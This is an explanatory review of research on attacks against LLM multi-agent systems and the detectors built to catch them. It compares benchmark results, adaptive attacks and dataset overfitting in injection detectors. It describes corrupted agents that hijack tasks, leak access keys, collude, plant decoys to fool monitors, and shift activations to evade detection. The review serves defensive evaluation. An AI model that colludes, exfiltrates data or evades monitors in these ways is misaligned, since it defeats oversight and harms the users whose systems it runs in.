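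The method is supervised, meaning it learns from conversations in which the researchers labeled the attacked agents. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained it on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents and report that it cut the ASR per agent by an average of about 21 points on CSQA and 22 on MMLU. The reductions were smaller for memory attacks (16 points) and tool attacks (13 points). The method still worked when they trained it on groups of eight agents and applied it to groups of 20 to 80. In the group of 65, the ASR after three rounds was 11.5% with the defense and 50.8% without.

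With Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, the attack success rate for tool attacks was higher with G-Safeguard than without it in all four kinds of graph. In the star graph, the rate rose from 16.7% to 25.0%.

An operator rarely has labeled examples of the next attack. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, therefore trained an unsupervised detector, which learns only from conversations with no attacker. To give it something to detect, they added random noise to the vectors of some honest agents and trained the model to push these fakes away from the rest. It describes each agent by its own message, its neighbors' messages and the average of the whole group. The suspicion score is

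score of agent i = −(1/N) × Σ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ), summed over all N agents j,

where zᵢ is the model's description of agent i and sim measures how closely two descriptions point in the same direction. An agent that resembles the others gets a low score, and the outlier gets a high one.

XG-Guard, which Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) present in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, also learns from attack-free conversations, but it scores single words as well as whole messages. It compares both with the average theme of the discussion and gives the word scores more weight when they agree with the message scores. An operator can also use the word scores to see why the system flagged an agent. In the paper's examples, the words that stand out come from demands that an answer be accepted or requests for personal details, although punctuation marks sometimes stand out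 too.

Pan and colleagues compared all three defenses on groups of GPT-4o-mini agents. The table shows their results for the star graph, with the AUC in brackets. The AUC is the probability, as a percentage, that the detector ranks a corrupted agent as more suspicious than an honest one. Guessing would score 50.

| Attack (star graph, ASR per agent after three rounds) | No defense | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
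|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompt, CSQA | 47.0% | 18.3% (100) | 23.3% (84) | 20.7% (91) |
| Malicious prompt, MMLU | 40.7% | 18.0% (99) | 26.0% (83) | 22.0% (93) |
| Malicious prompt, GSM8K | 15.0% | 6.7% (99) | 10.3% (71) | 11.7% (97) |
| Poisoned tool, InjecAgent | 39.2% | 6.4% (100) | 9.2% (94) | 5.2% (99) |
| False memory, CSQA | 26.0% | 3.3% (95) | 12.3% (75) | 0.7% (96) |

XG-Guard nearly matches the supervised method without using any labels. Its AUC is at least 87 in every test, though not always above 90 as the paper claims. But better detection doesn't always protect the group better. On GSM8K, XG-Guard identifies corrupted agents far more reliably than BlindGuard does, yet slightly more agents end up giving wrong answers. Many of the remaining wrong answers are probably ordinary mistakes, which detecting attackers can't prevent.

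The scores also depend on details that the shared method doesn't specify. Both papers tested three general-purpose anomaly detectors against false memories on CSQA, with GPT-4o-mini agents in a chain. The detectors lowered the ASR from 26.7% to between 13% and 19% in Miao and colleagues' tests, but raised it from 21.3% to about 40% in Pan and colleagues' tests. The two teams share members and describe nearly the same set-up, so a reader can't tell which result a third test would produce.

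### What the detectors are told in advance

In the main tests of BlindGuard, exactly three agents are corrupted, and the defense flags exactly three. XG-Guard's developers used the same budget. Miao and colleagues reasonably explain that some of the detectors they compared would otherwise flag nearly every agent. But an operator doesn't know how many agents are corrupted, and flagging too few can let more attacks succeed. When BlindGuard could flag only two agents, the ASR on MMLU in a chain rose from 19.3% to 26.7%. Miao and colleagues also tried a version that flags any agent above a fixed score, which did about as well in some settings but worse in others. Against false memories in a star, its ASR was 15.7%, compared with 9.3% for the version set to flag three.

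Cutting off an uncorrupted agent does little harm in these tests. On questions with no attacker, accuracy with BlindGuard stayed within two points of the undefended system's. All the agents are answering the same question, so the group can lose a few. An office system with separate agents for email, travel and invoices has no spares, so removing the wrong agent would stop the work.

Miao and colleagues tested their own method, BlindGuard, more thoroughly than many developers do. They trained another detector, G-Safeguard, on malicious prompts and tested it on false memories. Its AUC on CSQA was between 60 and 64, compared with about 95 when it was trained on the same kind of attack it was tested on. BlindGuard scored between 73 and 79 in the same comparison. They also tried corrupted agents that knew the correct answer and imitated its reasoning while arguing for a wrong one. BlindGuard's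 AUC stayed about the same, between 76 and 84. They call this an adaptive attack, but they describe only a single rewritten prompt, not repeated revision against the detector's scores.

BlindGuard's failure cases may be more informative than that test. It missed malicious agents that stayed on topic and added plausible caveats, and it flagged honest agents for reasoning in an unusual style. Both errors follow from its scoring rule, which measures how different an agent sounds from the group rather than whether it is doing harm.

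### Faulty workers and mixed attacks

Some researchers plant the corrupted agent in a system whose agents divide up the work. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems. The tasks were writing code, solving trick arithmetic problems, translating sentences and judging which of two texts is better.

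The experimenters corrupted agents in two ways. One method rewrites the agent's job description so that it keeps doing its job but makes errors that are hard to notice. The other leaves the agent unchanged but intercepts its messages and puts errors into a set share of the lines, 20% by default. The second method lets the experimenters control the amount of error, whereas agents with a malicious job description don't always follow it. GPT-3.5 agents sometimes lost track of their instructions to cause trouble and went back to fixing mistakes. GPT-4o agents followed the instructions better, and the average loss of performance grew from 11.4 to 18.2 points.

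Huang and colleagues found that system structure made a large difference. Linear systems, where each agent hands its work to the next, lost 23.7 points on average. Flat systems, where agents talk as equals, lost 10.5, and hierarchical ones lost 5.5. The researchers attribute the hierarchy's resilience to a top agent that sees several attempts at the same task and can discard a bad one. But they tested only two systems of each type, and one linear and one flat system ran only the code task, so the results are modest evidence for a general rule about structure.

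*NetSafe* (2025), another study of communication graphs, found that highly connected groups are more vulnerable to misinformation, which seems to conflict with the result above. It also found that task performance in a star-shaped graph fell by 29.7%. The two results are compatible if the effect of a connection depends on what agents use it for. Extra links can spread a false claim, but they can also let one agent check another's work. In a pipeline with a single programmer, no other agent has written a version of the code to compare against.

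The damage also depended on the task. A faulty agent lowered the score by 22.6 points in code and 4.7 in translation, where a small mistake barely changes the score. In some settings, injected errors improved the result, by up to 12.1% in one debate system that judged texts. An obvious planted bug could prompt another agent to ask for a correction, which sometimes also fixed an older mistake. An attacker who plants obvious errors can therefore do less damage than one who plants subtle errors, or even improve the result.

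Huang and colleagues also tested two repairs that don't try to identify the faulty agent. One tells every agent to challenge what it receives, and the other adds an inspector that reads and corrects all messages. In a linear system of an analyst, a programmer and a tester, a faulty programmer reduced accuracy on code from 76.2% to 43.3%. Using both repairs brought accuracy back up to 75.0%. This test is static too, because the faulty programmer had no information about the inspector.

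*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) includes both outside attackers and corrupted insiders. It has 300 attack cases in five scenarios, along with 100 harmless tasks for measuring usefulness. Some attacks arrive through a prompt or a tool's output, while others come from agents that are malicious from the start, including agents that collude. Researchers can therefore compare outside attacks with insider attacks, which they can't do with a quiz that has three planted liars.

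### An audit of 44 evaluations

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-agent security, covers 44 works whose main contribution is an evaluation. One of the most common settings gives the attacker control of an agent in the system. In 42 of the 44 works, the set of agents is fixed before the run starts, and the other two allow only limited creation of new agents under one administrator. Forty-two of the 44 works test an attack or failure, but only 16 of those also test a defense. Only 18 works report exactly how many agents took part, although the outcome of a vote among agents can depend heavily on that number.

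Thirteen of the works compute their own ASR, but they don't all count the same thing. Suppose two of eight agents are corrupted, and in every run they convert one of the six honest agents while the other five answer correctly. The ASR is 17% per honest agent. Per run, it is 100% if one conversion counts as success and 0% if the attacker has to change the majority answer. Yang and colleagues recommend putting the unit in the name, as in "per-run ASR", and stating exactly which event counts as a success.

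They also asked whether each evaluation shows that having several agents made a difference. In 21 works, the attack has a natural single-agent version that could have been tested for comparison, but only six include that comparison. The other 15 show that an attack succeeds against a group, but not whether it would have succeeded just as often against one agent working alone.

Testing a lone agent against the same malicious document as the group helps a developer choose a defense. If the lone agent is fooled as often as the group, the weakness is in the agent itself, and the developer should try single-agent defenses first. If the group is fooled much more often, something about the exchange of messages is making the problem worse, and defenses that monitor or cut links between agents can help.

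G-Safeguard's figures show both patterns. In the chain, tool attacks affected 3.1% of GPT-4o-mini agents before the discussion and 36.5% after three rounds, so nearly all the damage came with the discussion. Among Llama 3.1 70B agents, the rate was already 50.0% before the discussion and rose to 69.6%. Reporting only the final rates would make both look like failures of the group. A full single-agent test would go further than a score from before the discussion, by giving one agent the whole task and as much computing as the group.

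Some attacks have no single-agent version. Two agents can collude, but one can't. For these, Yang and colleagues suggest keeping the group and changing the relationship under study, for example by removing a communication link. Of the 36 works where this kind of comparison applies, 12 made one. (Some works test several attacks and belong to both counts.)

Huang and colleagues did run a single agent, though for a slightly different purpose. Without faulty agents, the multi-agent systems beat it by about five points on average. With one faulty agent, they could lose that advantage or do worse than the single agent. This comparison, which an ASR alone can't provide, is useful for deciding whether to use several agents at all.

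### What the recipe assumes about a compromise

In the standard quiz test, the attacker already controls some members of the group, usually a minority, and keeps the same ones throughout. The attacker does not compromise the vote counter, the detector or the message system. Yang and colleagues distinguish this attacker from three others: one who controls outside content, one who acts as a user, and one who controls shared infrastructure such as the memory store or the coordinator. An attacker who controls the coordinator does not need to persuade the other agents.

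The recipe also leaves out how the attacker got in. The overall risk is a sum over the possible numbers of corrupted agents:

chance of harm = Σ P(k) × h(k), summed over k,

where P(k) is the chance that exactly k agents are corrupted and h(k) is the chance of harm if they are. A test that always plants three agents estimates h(3). It can't say whether three corrupted agents will turn up once a week or never. Three may also be an unlikely number. Agents that run on the same model and read the same documents may well fall for the same malicious text, in which case the attacker could end up with all eight.

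In some attacks, no agent is corrupted in this sense. Yang and colleagues describe one in which a malicious instruction arrives in outside content and passes through several honest specialist agents to one that can run code or send email. Each step looks reasonable to the agent that takes it, so a detector that looks for a single lying agent has none to find.

Experimenters also choose how openly the corrupted agent misbehaves. In the quiz tests, it argues for a wrong answer to a question the other agents can work out themselves, so it tends to stand out. A real attacker might have a corrupted agent do good work for weeks and then change one account number. The faulty programming agents in Huang and colleagues' study come closer to this because most of their work is sound, but they too make errors in every task.

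Finally, the worst outcome in a quiz is a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and the attacker has to convince other agents to achieve even that. In the office system, a corrupted agent that pays invoices can send money to a thief without convincing any other agent. The damage there depends on which agent the attacker controls and what that agent is allowed to do, and a majority of honest agents may not prevent it.

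### The case for starting with a corrupted agent

It is still reasonable to test a system by assuming that an agent has been compromised. Engineers who study fault tolerance have long designed networks to survive some number of components that fail or send false information, without asking what caused the fault. Attackers find new ways into a system, and a defense that only works against known methods will miss them. An agent may also be faulty or malicious without any break-in, because its developer was careless or dishonest. Huang and colleagues point out that a system may combine agents from several companies, with no central control over their quality.

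Planting an agent that is already corrupted also saves effort. If a break-in succeeds once in a thousand attempts, researchers would need thousands of runs to collect a few cases of what happens next. With a planted agent, every run provides a case. These cases are useful for studying containment, or how far the damage spreads once one agent has gone wrong.

The conclusions of fault-tolerance research, however, depend on a strict limit on how many components are faulty. The classical guarantee of agreement allows faulty components to lie arbitrarily, but requires that they make up fewer than a third of all components. A group therefore needs at least ten agents to tolerate three faulty ones. The guarantee doesn't cover Yang and colleagues' example of three bad agents among seven, and it wouldn't cover three among eight. A trusted vote counter relaxes the requirement, but only if the honest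 agents reliably agree on the right answer.

The guarantee also covers every possible behavior of the faulty components, including the most damaging one, whereas a benchmark that gives three planted agents a particular prompt tests only one behavior. G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and XG-Guard judge agents by what they write, so their performance depends on which behavior the experimenters chose.

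## Whether multi-agent defenses survive a different system or a subtler attacker

G-Safeguard and BlindGuard look for the corrupted agent in a group and cut its links to the others. Their developers tested them on groups of near-identical agents that answer the same quiz question in rounds. Many products work differently. The code editor Cursor, for example, divides programming work among planners, workers and reviewers. In 2026, one research team tried these defenses on specialized agents, and another tried them on agents that don't act in rounds. Both teams reported much weaker results.

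### Six existing systems and one corrupted agent

*ACIARENA* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark around six multi-agent systems already published by other researchers. MetaGPT imitates a software company, with a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester. AutoGen pairs an assistant with a stand-in for the user. CAMEL and AgentVerse each have four agents, including a critic. In LLM Debate and Self Consistency, several agents answer the same question and an aggregator combines their answers.

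The tasks cover mathematics, programming, science and medicine. A language model picked problems that are hard and that split naturally into parts, because on an easy problem a single agent could do all the work and hide the damage done to the rest. Combining the tasks with 28 attacks gives 1,356 test cases. The attacker gets in through one of three surfaces:

- an agent's inputs, such as its instructions, memory or tool descriptions
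- the profile that defines the agent's role
- the messages that agents send each other

The attacker also has one of three goals. Hijacking makes the system do something the user didn't ask for, disruption makes the user's task fail, and exfiltration leaks confidential data such as an access key. An and colleagues score the system's final response, so their ASR is per test case, whereas the ASR in the quiz tests is per agent.

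Each test has one corrupted agent, which An and colleagues justify by citing fault-tolerance research. But the classical guarantee requires at least four agents to tolerate one that is faulty. AutoGen has two, so the attacker controls half of the agents.

A program wrote the attacks. It started from a goal, generated variants, ran them on several of the systems, and kept the variant that a language model judged most harmful and most similar to ordinary text. It repeated this process a fixed number of times. The program ran this search without any of the defenses in place, so the attacks are tuned to multi-agent systems in general but not adapted to any defense.

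Without defenses, hijacking GPT-4o-mini agents succeeded in 100% of programming cases in MetaGPT and LLM Debate but only 20% in CAMEL. CAMEL's lower rate is partly due to its weakness at programming, since it solved just 14% of the tasks when it wasn't under attack. An and colleagues found that an earlier attack, CORBA, succeeded almost every time with some role descriptions and rarely with others, even in groups of agents with the same communication graph. A defense tested on several graphs but only one role has therefore faced less variety than the number of graphs suggests.

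### G-Safeguard among specialists

An and colleagues tested defenses on the programming tasks in three of the systems. The table shows results for G-Safeguard, for a simple defense that repeats the user's task, and for their own ACI-Sentinel. After each step, ACI-Sentinel uses a language model to delete anything in an agent's message that isn't relevant to the user's request.

| System and defense | Benign utility | Hijacking ASR | Disruption ASR | Exfiltration ASR |
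|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, no defense | 57.8% | 92.8% | 96.4% | 54.0% |
| AutoGen, G-Safeguard | 40.0% | 67.2% | 96.4% | 34.0% |
| AutoGen, repeated task | 66.7% | 79.7% | 78.7% | 60.0% |
| AutoGen, ACI-Sentinel | 52.2% | 8.1% | 82.9% | 0.2% |
| AgentVerse, no defense | 60.0% | 50.3% | 60.4% | 61.6% |
| AgentVerse, G-Safeguard | 46.7% | 33.1% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
| AgentVerse, repeated task | 66.7% | 32.5% | 60.4% | 58.0% |
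| AgentVerse, ACI-Sentinel | 62.2% | 11.7% | 73.8% | 9.1% |
| MetaGPT, no defense | 57.8% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 60.4% |
| MetaGPT, G-Safeguard | 31.1% | 46.4% | 92.9% | 42.9% |
| MetaGPT, repeated task | 51.1% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 71.6% |
| MetaGPT, ACI-Sentinel | 44.4% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 9.8% |

G-Safeguard provides some protection against hijacking and exfiltration, which became less successful in all three systems. On AutoGen, it cut the hijacking ASR from 92.78% to 67.22%. But benign utility fell from 57.78% to 40% on AutoGen and by almost half on MetaGPT. Disruption became no less successful in any of the systems, and on AgentVerse its ASR rose from 60.44% to 74.67%. A likely reason is that the defense may itself cause the task to fail, as a disruptive attacker intends, when it cuts off an agent whose work the others need.

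An and colleagues attribute G-Safeguard's poor results to the setting its developers built it for. In that setting, the communication graph varies, every agent has the same profile, and a majority vote decides the outcome. In MetaGPT, by contrast, the architect and the tester are supposed to write different things, and only the engineer can supply the code. This explanation fits the pattern of results, but An and colleagues proposed it after seeing them. A direct test would give MetaGPT's agents identical roles, or add spare engineers, and check whether G-Safeguard performs better.

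The utility figures are also less precise than they look. They are all multiples of 1/90, which suggests 30 tasks run three times each. With so few tasks, the size of any measured drop is only a rough estimate, though G-Safeguard lowered utility in all three systems.

### A defense that helps against one goal and hurts against another

Repeating the user's task more than halved the attack success rate (ASR) on AgentDojo without reducing utility. In MetaGPT, it worked even better against two of the three attack goals. The ASR for hijacking fell from 79.44% to 10%, and the ASR for disruption fell to zero. But the ASR for exfiltration rose from 60.44% to 71.56%. The changes on AutoGen were in the same directions but smaller, with hijacking down 13 points and exfiltration up 6.

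An and colleagues attribute the difference to how each attack relates to the user's task. A hijacker wants the agents to drop the task, so a reminder helps them return to it. The exfiltration attacks make the leak look like part of the task, so the system writes the program the user asked for and includes the secret in it. Reminding the agents of the task also reinforces the attacker's request, and the agents pass that request on to one another. In AgentVerse, however, exfiltration fell slightly.

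This defense would have looked worth using for MetaGPT in a benchmark with only hijacking attacks. The same would be true of an average over all three goals, since the two large improvements outweigh the one deterioration. But an operator mainly worried about leaked access keys would have been worse off with it.

The ProtectAI injection detector also did badly. With it, hijacking attacks on MetaGPT succeeded 91% of the time, up from the rate without it, and MetaGPT's benign utility fell to 26%. An and colleagues think messages from a corrupted agent lack the telltale wording of attacks written to trick a model, because the other agents already trust the sender.

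ACI-Sentinel did much better against hijacking and exfiltration, but on AgentVerse it raised the disruption ASR to 73.78%, almost as high as G-Safeguard did.

### When agents do not act in rounds

In *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, the systems differ in when their agents act. In a synchronous system, all agents act once per round. In an asynchronous one, an agent acts whenever it has a task and the results it depends on are ready, so some agents may act five times while others wait.

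Xu and colleagues measure how well a defense identifies corrupted agents with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged agents that really are corrupted. Recall is the share of corrupted agents that the defense flags. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. Suppose three of eight agents are corrupted and a detector flags four, including two of the three. Its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.67 and its F1 is 0.57. A useless detector that flags all eight has a precision of 0.375, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.55, so a detector can get an F1 around 0.5 without distinguishing corrupted agents from the others.

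Their own detector, AcMAS, monitors activations, the numbers inside the language model as it writes, rather than the agents' messages. It computes the average direction of the activations in the model's last layer during runs with no attacker, then flags any agent whose activations point too far from that average. It pushes the flagged agent's activations back toward normal and has the agent answer again, so the group keeps all its members.

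The tests used five datasets, and the corrupted agents received false information as ordinary text, manipulated tool outputs or poisoned memories. Xu and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.94 for AcMAS and 0.72 for the graph-based baselines in synchronous systems, and 0.93 and 0.38 in asynchronous ones. The two baseline figures aren't comparable, because 0.72 roughly matches G-Safeguard's score alone, while 0.38 is about the average of G-Safeguard and BlindGuard. G-Safeguard fell from about 0.71 in synchronous systems to 0.43 in asynchronous ones, and BlindGuard fell from 0.56 to 0.33.

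Even so, the asynchronous results are bad. G-Safeguard flagged between 49% and 55% of corrupted agents and between 45% and 50% of honest ones, which is close to random guessing. BlindGuard flagged honest agents more often than corrupted ones. Before any cutoff was applied, its suspicion scores ranked the agents only slightly better than chance.

Timing affects these methods because they judge each agent's message alongside its neighbors' messages, and they learn what normal combinations look like from conversations in which every agent speaks once per round. In an asynchronous office, the travel agent may have just finished its third booking while the invoice agent's last message is an hour old and the email agent hasn't written anything. The detector then receives a combination unlike any it learned from, even if every agent is honest. This difference between the data a defense was built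 on and the data it later receives is called a distribution shift. AcMAS checks one agent at a time, so stale messages from neighbors don't distort its comparison in the same way.

The two kinds of system may have differed in their agents' roles as well as in timing. Xu and colleagues say the roles were identical, but in their formal description asynchronous agents have specialized role prompts, while synchronous agents typically share one. If the roles did differ, part of the drop is due to specialization, the problem An and colleagues describe.

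In both studies, cutting off agents limited how well the group could do its task. Xu and colleagues split the work among five specialists on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. With no attack, the group gave exactly the right answer 62.1% of the time. Under attack, this fell to 4.4%. G-Safeguard reduced the ASR from 88% to 15% but brought accuracy back only to 35.5%. Removing the agent that retrieves documents stops the attack but leaves the last agent with nothing to reason from. AcMAS, which corrects agents instead of removing them, brought accuracy back to 61.9%.

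AcMAS also has trouble transferring to a different system. When Xu and colleagues computed its baseline, an average of normal behavior, from quiz questions and applied it to tool-using agents, it flagged every honest agent, and its F1 fell to 0.49. Adding 100 attack-free runs from the new setting changed nothing, but F1 recovered to 0.86 with 200 runs and 0.92 with 300. They say that discarding the old baseline and computing a new one would take only 50 to 100 runs. That is little work for an operator who notices that the work has changed and can be sure the new runs contain no attack. AcMAS also works only with models whose activations the operator can read, which excludes agents that run on another company's closed model.

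### Attacks that developers adapt to their own defenses

None of the attacks in these tests was adapted to the defense. Miao and colleagues did test one attack aimed at their own defense, BlindGuard. It is a single rewritten prompt that tells corrupted agents to imitate the reasoning for the right answer while arguing for a wrong one. They ran it on only one quiz dataset, CSQA, with GPT-4o-mini agents. The table compares it with the original attack. An AUC of 50 is equivalent to guessing.

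| Communication graph | AUC, original prompt | AUC, rewritten prompt | ASR per agent, original | ASR per agent, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 80.0 | 76.9 | 23.7% | 21.4% |
| Tree | 74.7 | 76.0 | 24.0% | 27.7% |
| Star | 85.8 | 83.6 | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| Random | 75.1 | 77.8 | 30.0% | 21.3% |

On average, the rewritten attack did slightly less damage than the original. Miao and colleagues take this as evidence that BlindGuard is robust, but they don't report how the rewritten prompt performs against a group with no defense, so it may just be a weaker attack. An agent that copies the reasoning for the right answer could be less convincing when it argues for the wrong one, and may even help its neighbors. The AUC is better evidence because it shows that the disguise didn't hide the corrupted agents, though only one disguise was tested.

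They also tested a form of collusion in which one corrupted agent writes something irrelevant as a decoy for the detector while the others stay subtle. In the star graph, the ASR after three rounds was 35.7% with no defense, 20.0% with G-Safeguard and 17.3% with BlindGuard. Because this test includes an undefended group, it shows that the defenses reduced the ASR. But BlindGuard's standard setting flags as many agents as the experimenters corrupt, so it can flag the decoy and still flag the other two attackers. A decoy would be more useful against a defense that isn't given the number of attackers.

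An and colleagues came closer to a proper adaptive attack. They reran their automatic search against systems protected by ACI-Sentinel, so the program could keep whatever worked despite the defense. The hijacking ASR rose from 6.67% to 36.67% on AutoGen, from 3.33% to 13.33% on AgentVerse, and from 0% to 10% on MetaGPT. These figures fit about 30 cases per system, so the 10% is probably three successes. ACI-Sentinel still blocked most of the attacks, but its static score on AutoGen had understated the risk by a factor of more than five. This result is more credible than a passing score would be, because the developers were reporting a weakness in their own defense.

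Xu and colleagues leave adaptive attacks on AcMAS to future work. They argue that an attacker would have to shift the agents' activations slowly over many inputs without any single input triggering the alarm. That sounds difficult, but nobody has measured how difficult it is.

### How far to trust a rival's test

No one outside the teams that built G-Safeguard and BlindGuard appears to have published an adaptive attack on either defense. More broadly, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most security evaluations of agents use a fixed attack and that most don't report how often a defense flags legitimate behavior.

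Most outside tests of these defenses come from teams proposing a competing defense, such as An and colleagues with ACI-Sentinel and Xu and colleagues with AcMAS. These teams have little reason to tune a rival's method carefully, and tuning can matter a lot for a method like G-Safeguard, which learns from labeled examples. Results for the same defense vary between teams. Miao and colleagues found that G-Safeguard cut the ASR from 26.0% to 1.7% for GPT-4o-mini agents arranged in a star and attacked with false memories from the PoisonRAG dataset. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, report a fall from 60.6% to only 41.3% with the same model, graph and dataset. Part of the gap may come from a difference in counting, because Shi and colleagues define the ASR per question. Their own defense, which simulates a message's effect on the group before delivering it, cut the ASR to 1.9%. They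 too used eight agents, three attackers and prewritten attacks, so the usual test had changed little by June 2026.

ACIArena's prewritten attacks weaken some of its conclusions more than others. When a fixed attack gets past G-Safeguard two times in three, an attacker who adapts should do at least as well, so the result is good evidence that the defense is weak. The low attack success rates against ACI-Sentinel are less informative because an adaptive attacker may do better, as its adaptive test confirmed. The choice of models is a more serious limitation. An and colleagues, citing cost, used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, all far behind the agents of late 2026. Newer models may refuse more of the attacks or carry them out more competently.

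In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) tested a defense on ACIArena and five other benchmarks, using newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Grok-4.3. The defense checks each message and action against written rules about what every agent may do and whom it may contact. Over all six benchmarks, it reduced the ASR by 71.5% to 86.3% relative to unguarded agents. Here too, the developers tested their own defense. A coding agent wrote the rules from each benchmark's documentation and a sample of its cases. Those cases were not used for scoring, but the rules still fit the benchmark better than an operator's rules would fit attacks nobody has described yet.

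*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for comparing existing defenses in realistic settings such as web browsing and work on real open-source code. The researchers had no defense of their own to promote. They tested four approaches: security warnings in the prompt, a monitor that checks each action separately, a guardian agent that also remembers earlier actions, and a design that isolates untrusted text from the model that acts. In a programming test where a weaker model, GPT-5 Nano, oversaw a corrupted GPT-5.4 agent, the monitor cut the attacker's success rate by 60 percentage points. Neither the monitor nor the guardian gave measurable protection against agents that colluded. None of the four defenses worked against all three threats tested, which were misuse by the user, a corrupted agent and collusion.

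*MAStrike* (2026) describes a similar weakness in guardrails that the software company Salesforce developed for business use. The researchers recorded more than 1,000 turns of coordinated attacks on a simulated customer-management system and had the guardrails review the logs afterward. Some guardrails were twice as accurate against one combination of colluding agents as against another. They often missed attacks whose steps were each plausible alone and harmful only in sequence.

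Hagag and colleagues point out that the attacks in ORBIT are also fixed templates. The 60-point reduction therefore comes from tests against an attacker who never learns what the monitor blocks.

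## How detectors overfit to known attacks

A detector can also fail against an attacker who knows nothing about it. Developers usually train detectors on collections of attacks and harmless texts, and a detector may learn to recognize which collection a text came from instead of whether it is an attack. It then does well on new text from the same sources and much worse on text from other sources.

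### Recognizing the dataset

Suppose a developer trains a detector on harmless emails from the archive of Enron, an energy company, and malicious emails from the LLMail-Inject contest. Any clue that distinguishes the two sources, such as the layout of the subject line or the names of Enron staff, also distinguishes harmless emails from malicious ones. The detector can score almost perfectly without learning to recognize instructions aimed at an agent. Testing it on more emails from the same two sources won't expose the problem, because they contain the same clues.

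*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this kind of test overstates a detector's performance. The study uses 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 samples in total, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include indirect prompt injections, requests for harmful material, attempts to extract a password, and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to ignore its safety rules. Fomin merged two similar datasets, leaving 17 for the main test. Six of these contain only attacks, five only harmless text, and six both.

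The detector is a probe, a simple classifier that takes a language model's activations as the model reads a text, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. Fomin tested it with ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles all the samples, trains on four fifths of them and tests on the rest, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. Fomin also used leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains on every dataset except one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each dataset.

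Each score is an AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless text. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Model that the probe reads | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, but the two figures for the smallest model differ by nearly 17 points. A fall from 0.996 to 0.912 means the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

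The Llama probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of new Enron emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it didn't. Nearly all the other emails in the collection contain attacks, so without Enron the probe probably learned to associate email itself with attacks. An email assistant that relied on such a probe could wrongly flag many harmless emails.

Datasets that contain only attacks or only harmless text make this mistake easy, but they don't explain the whole gap. On five datasets that mix the two, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average when the probe had not trained on the dataset. Part of the gap also comes from lost training data, because leaving out a dataset removes anything the probe could have learned from it about real attacks. Fomin accepts that the test may be too harsh or too lenient, depending on how closely the datasets resemble the traffic a detector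 will process.

### Shortcuts that are hard to remove

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer only because of how someone assembled the data. To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, each ideally standing for one recognizable concept. A probe trained on those features gives each one a weight. Fomin then measured how much of the weight survives when a dataset is missing:

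retention of feature j = the smallest value of (weight of j without dataset i) ÷ (weight of j with all datasets), over all datasets i.

If a feature's weight drops from 4 to 1 when one dataset is left out, its retention is at most 0.25. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that rule, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama were shortcuts, as were 44% on Gemma. The percentage depends heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, it ranges from 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

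The datasets do contain shortcuts. A separate classifier could tell which of the 18 datasets a text came from 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. But deleting all 14 shortcuts found on Llama changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because the probe had other features that served the same purpose. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight and training the detector against a second network that predicts which dataset an example came from. Their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset gave the worst result. It improved detection of LLMail-Inject attacks by 21.4 points but reduced detection of InjecAgent attacks by 34.4, apparently because some of the information that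 identifies a dataset also helps identify an attack.

Despite its losses, the probe often did better than detectors already in use. The table compares them on indirect prompt injections. In each row, Fomin set the probe's flagging threshold so that both detectors had the same false-positive rate (the share of harmless texts flagged).

| Detector | False-positive rate | Attacks it caught | Attacks the probe caught |
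|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, Meta's attack detector | 0.4% | 37.3% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard, Meta's filter for harmful conversations | 3.0% | 27.4% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, asked whether the text is safe | 4.4% | 7.1% | 64.9% |

According to the paper's summary, the probe outperformed all three detectors on indirect attacks, but Prompt Guard 2 caught nearly twice as many at its own strict setting. Of two other released detectors, ProtectAI's caught only 8% of indirect injections and flagged 4.2% of harmless texts, while deepset's caught nearly all the injections but flagged 82.4% of harmless texts.

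### New subjects, formats and disguises

Leaving out a dataset changes many things at once, but Shire and Kim (2026) changed them one at a time in *PIDS-Bench*. They trained a word-frequency detector and two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, on the same data. All three did well on new samples from the same sources, with F1 scores between 0.966 and 0.988.

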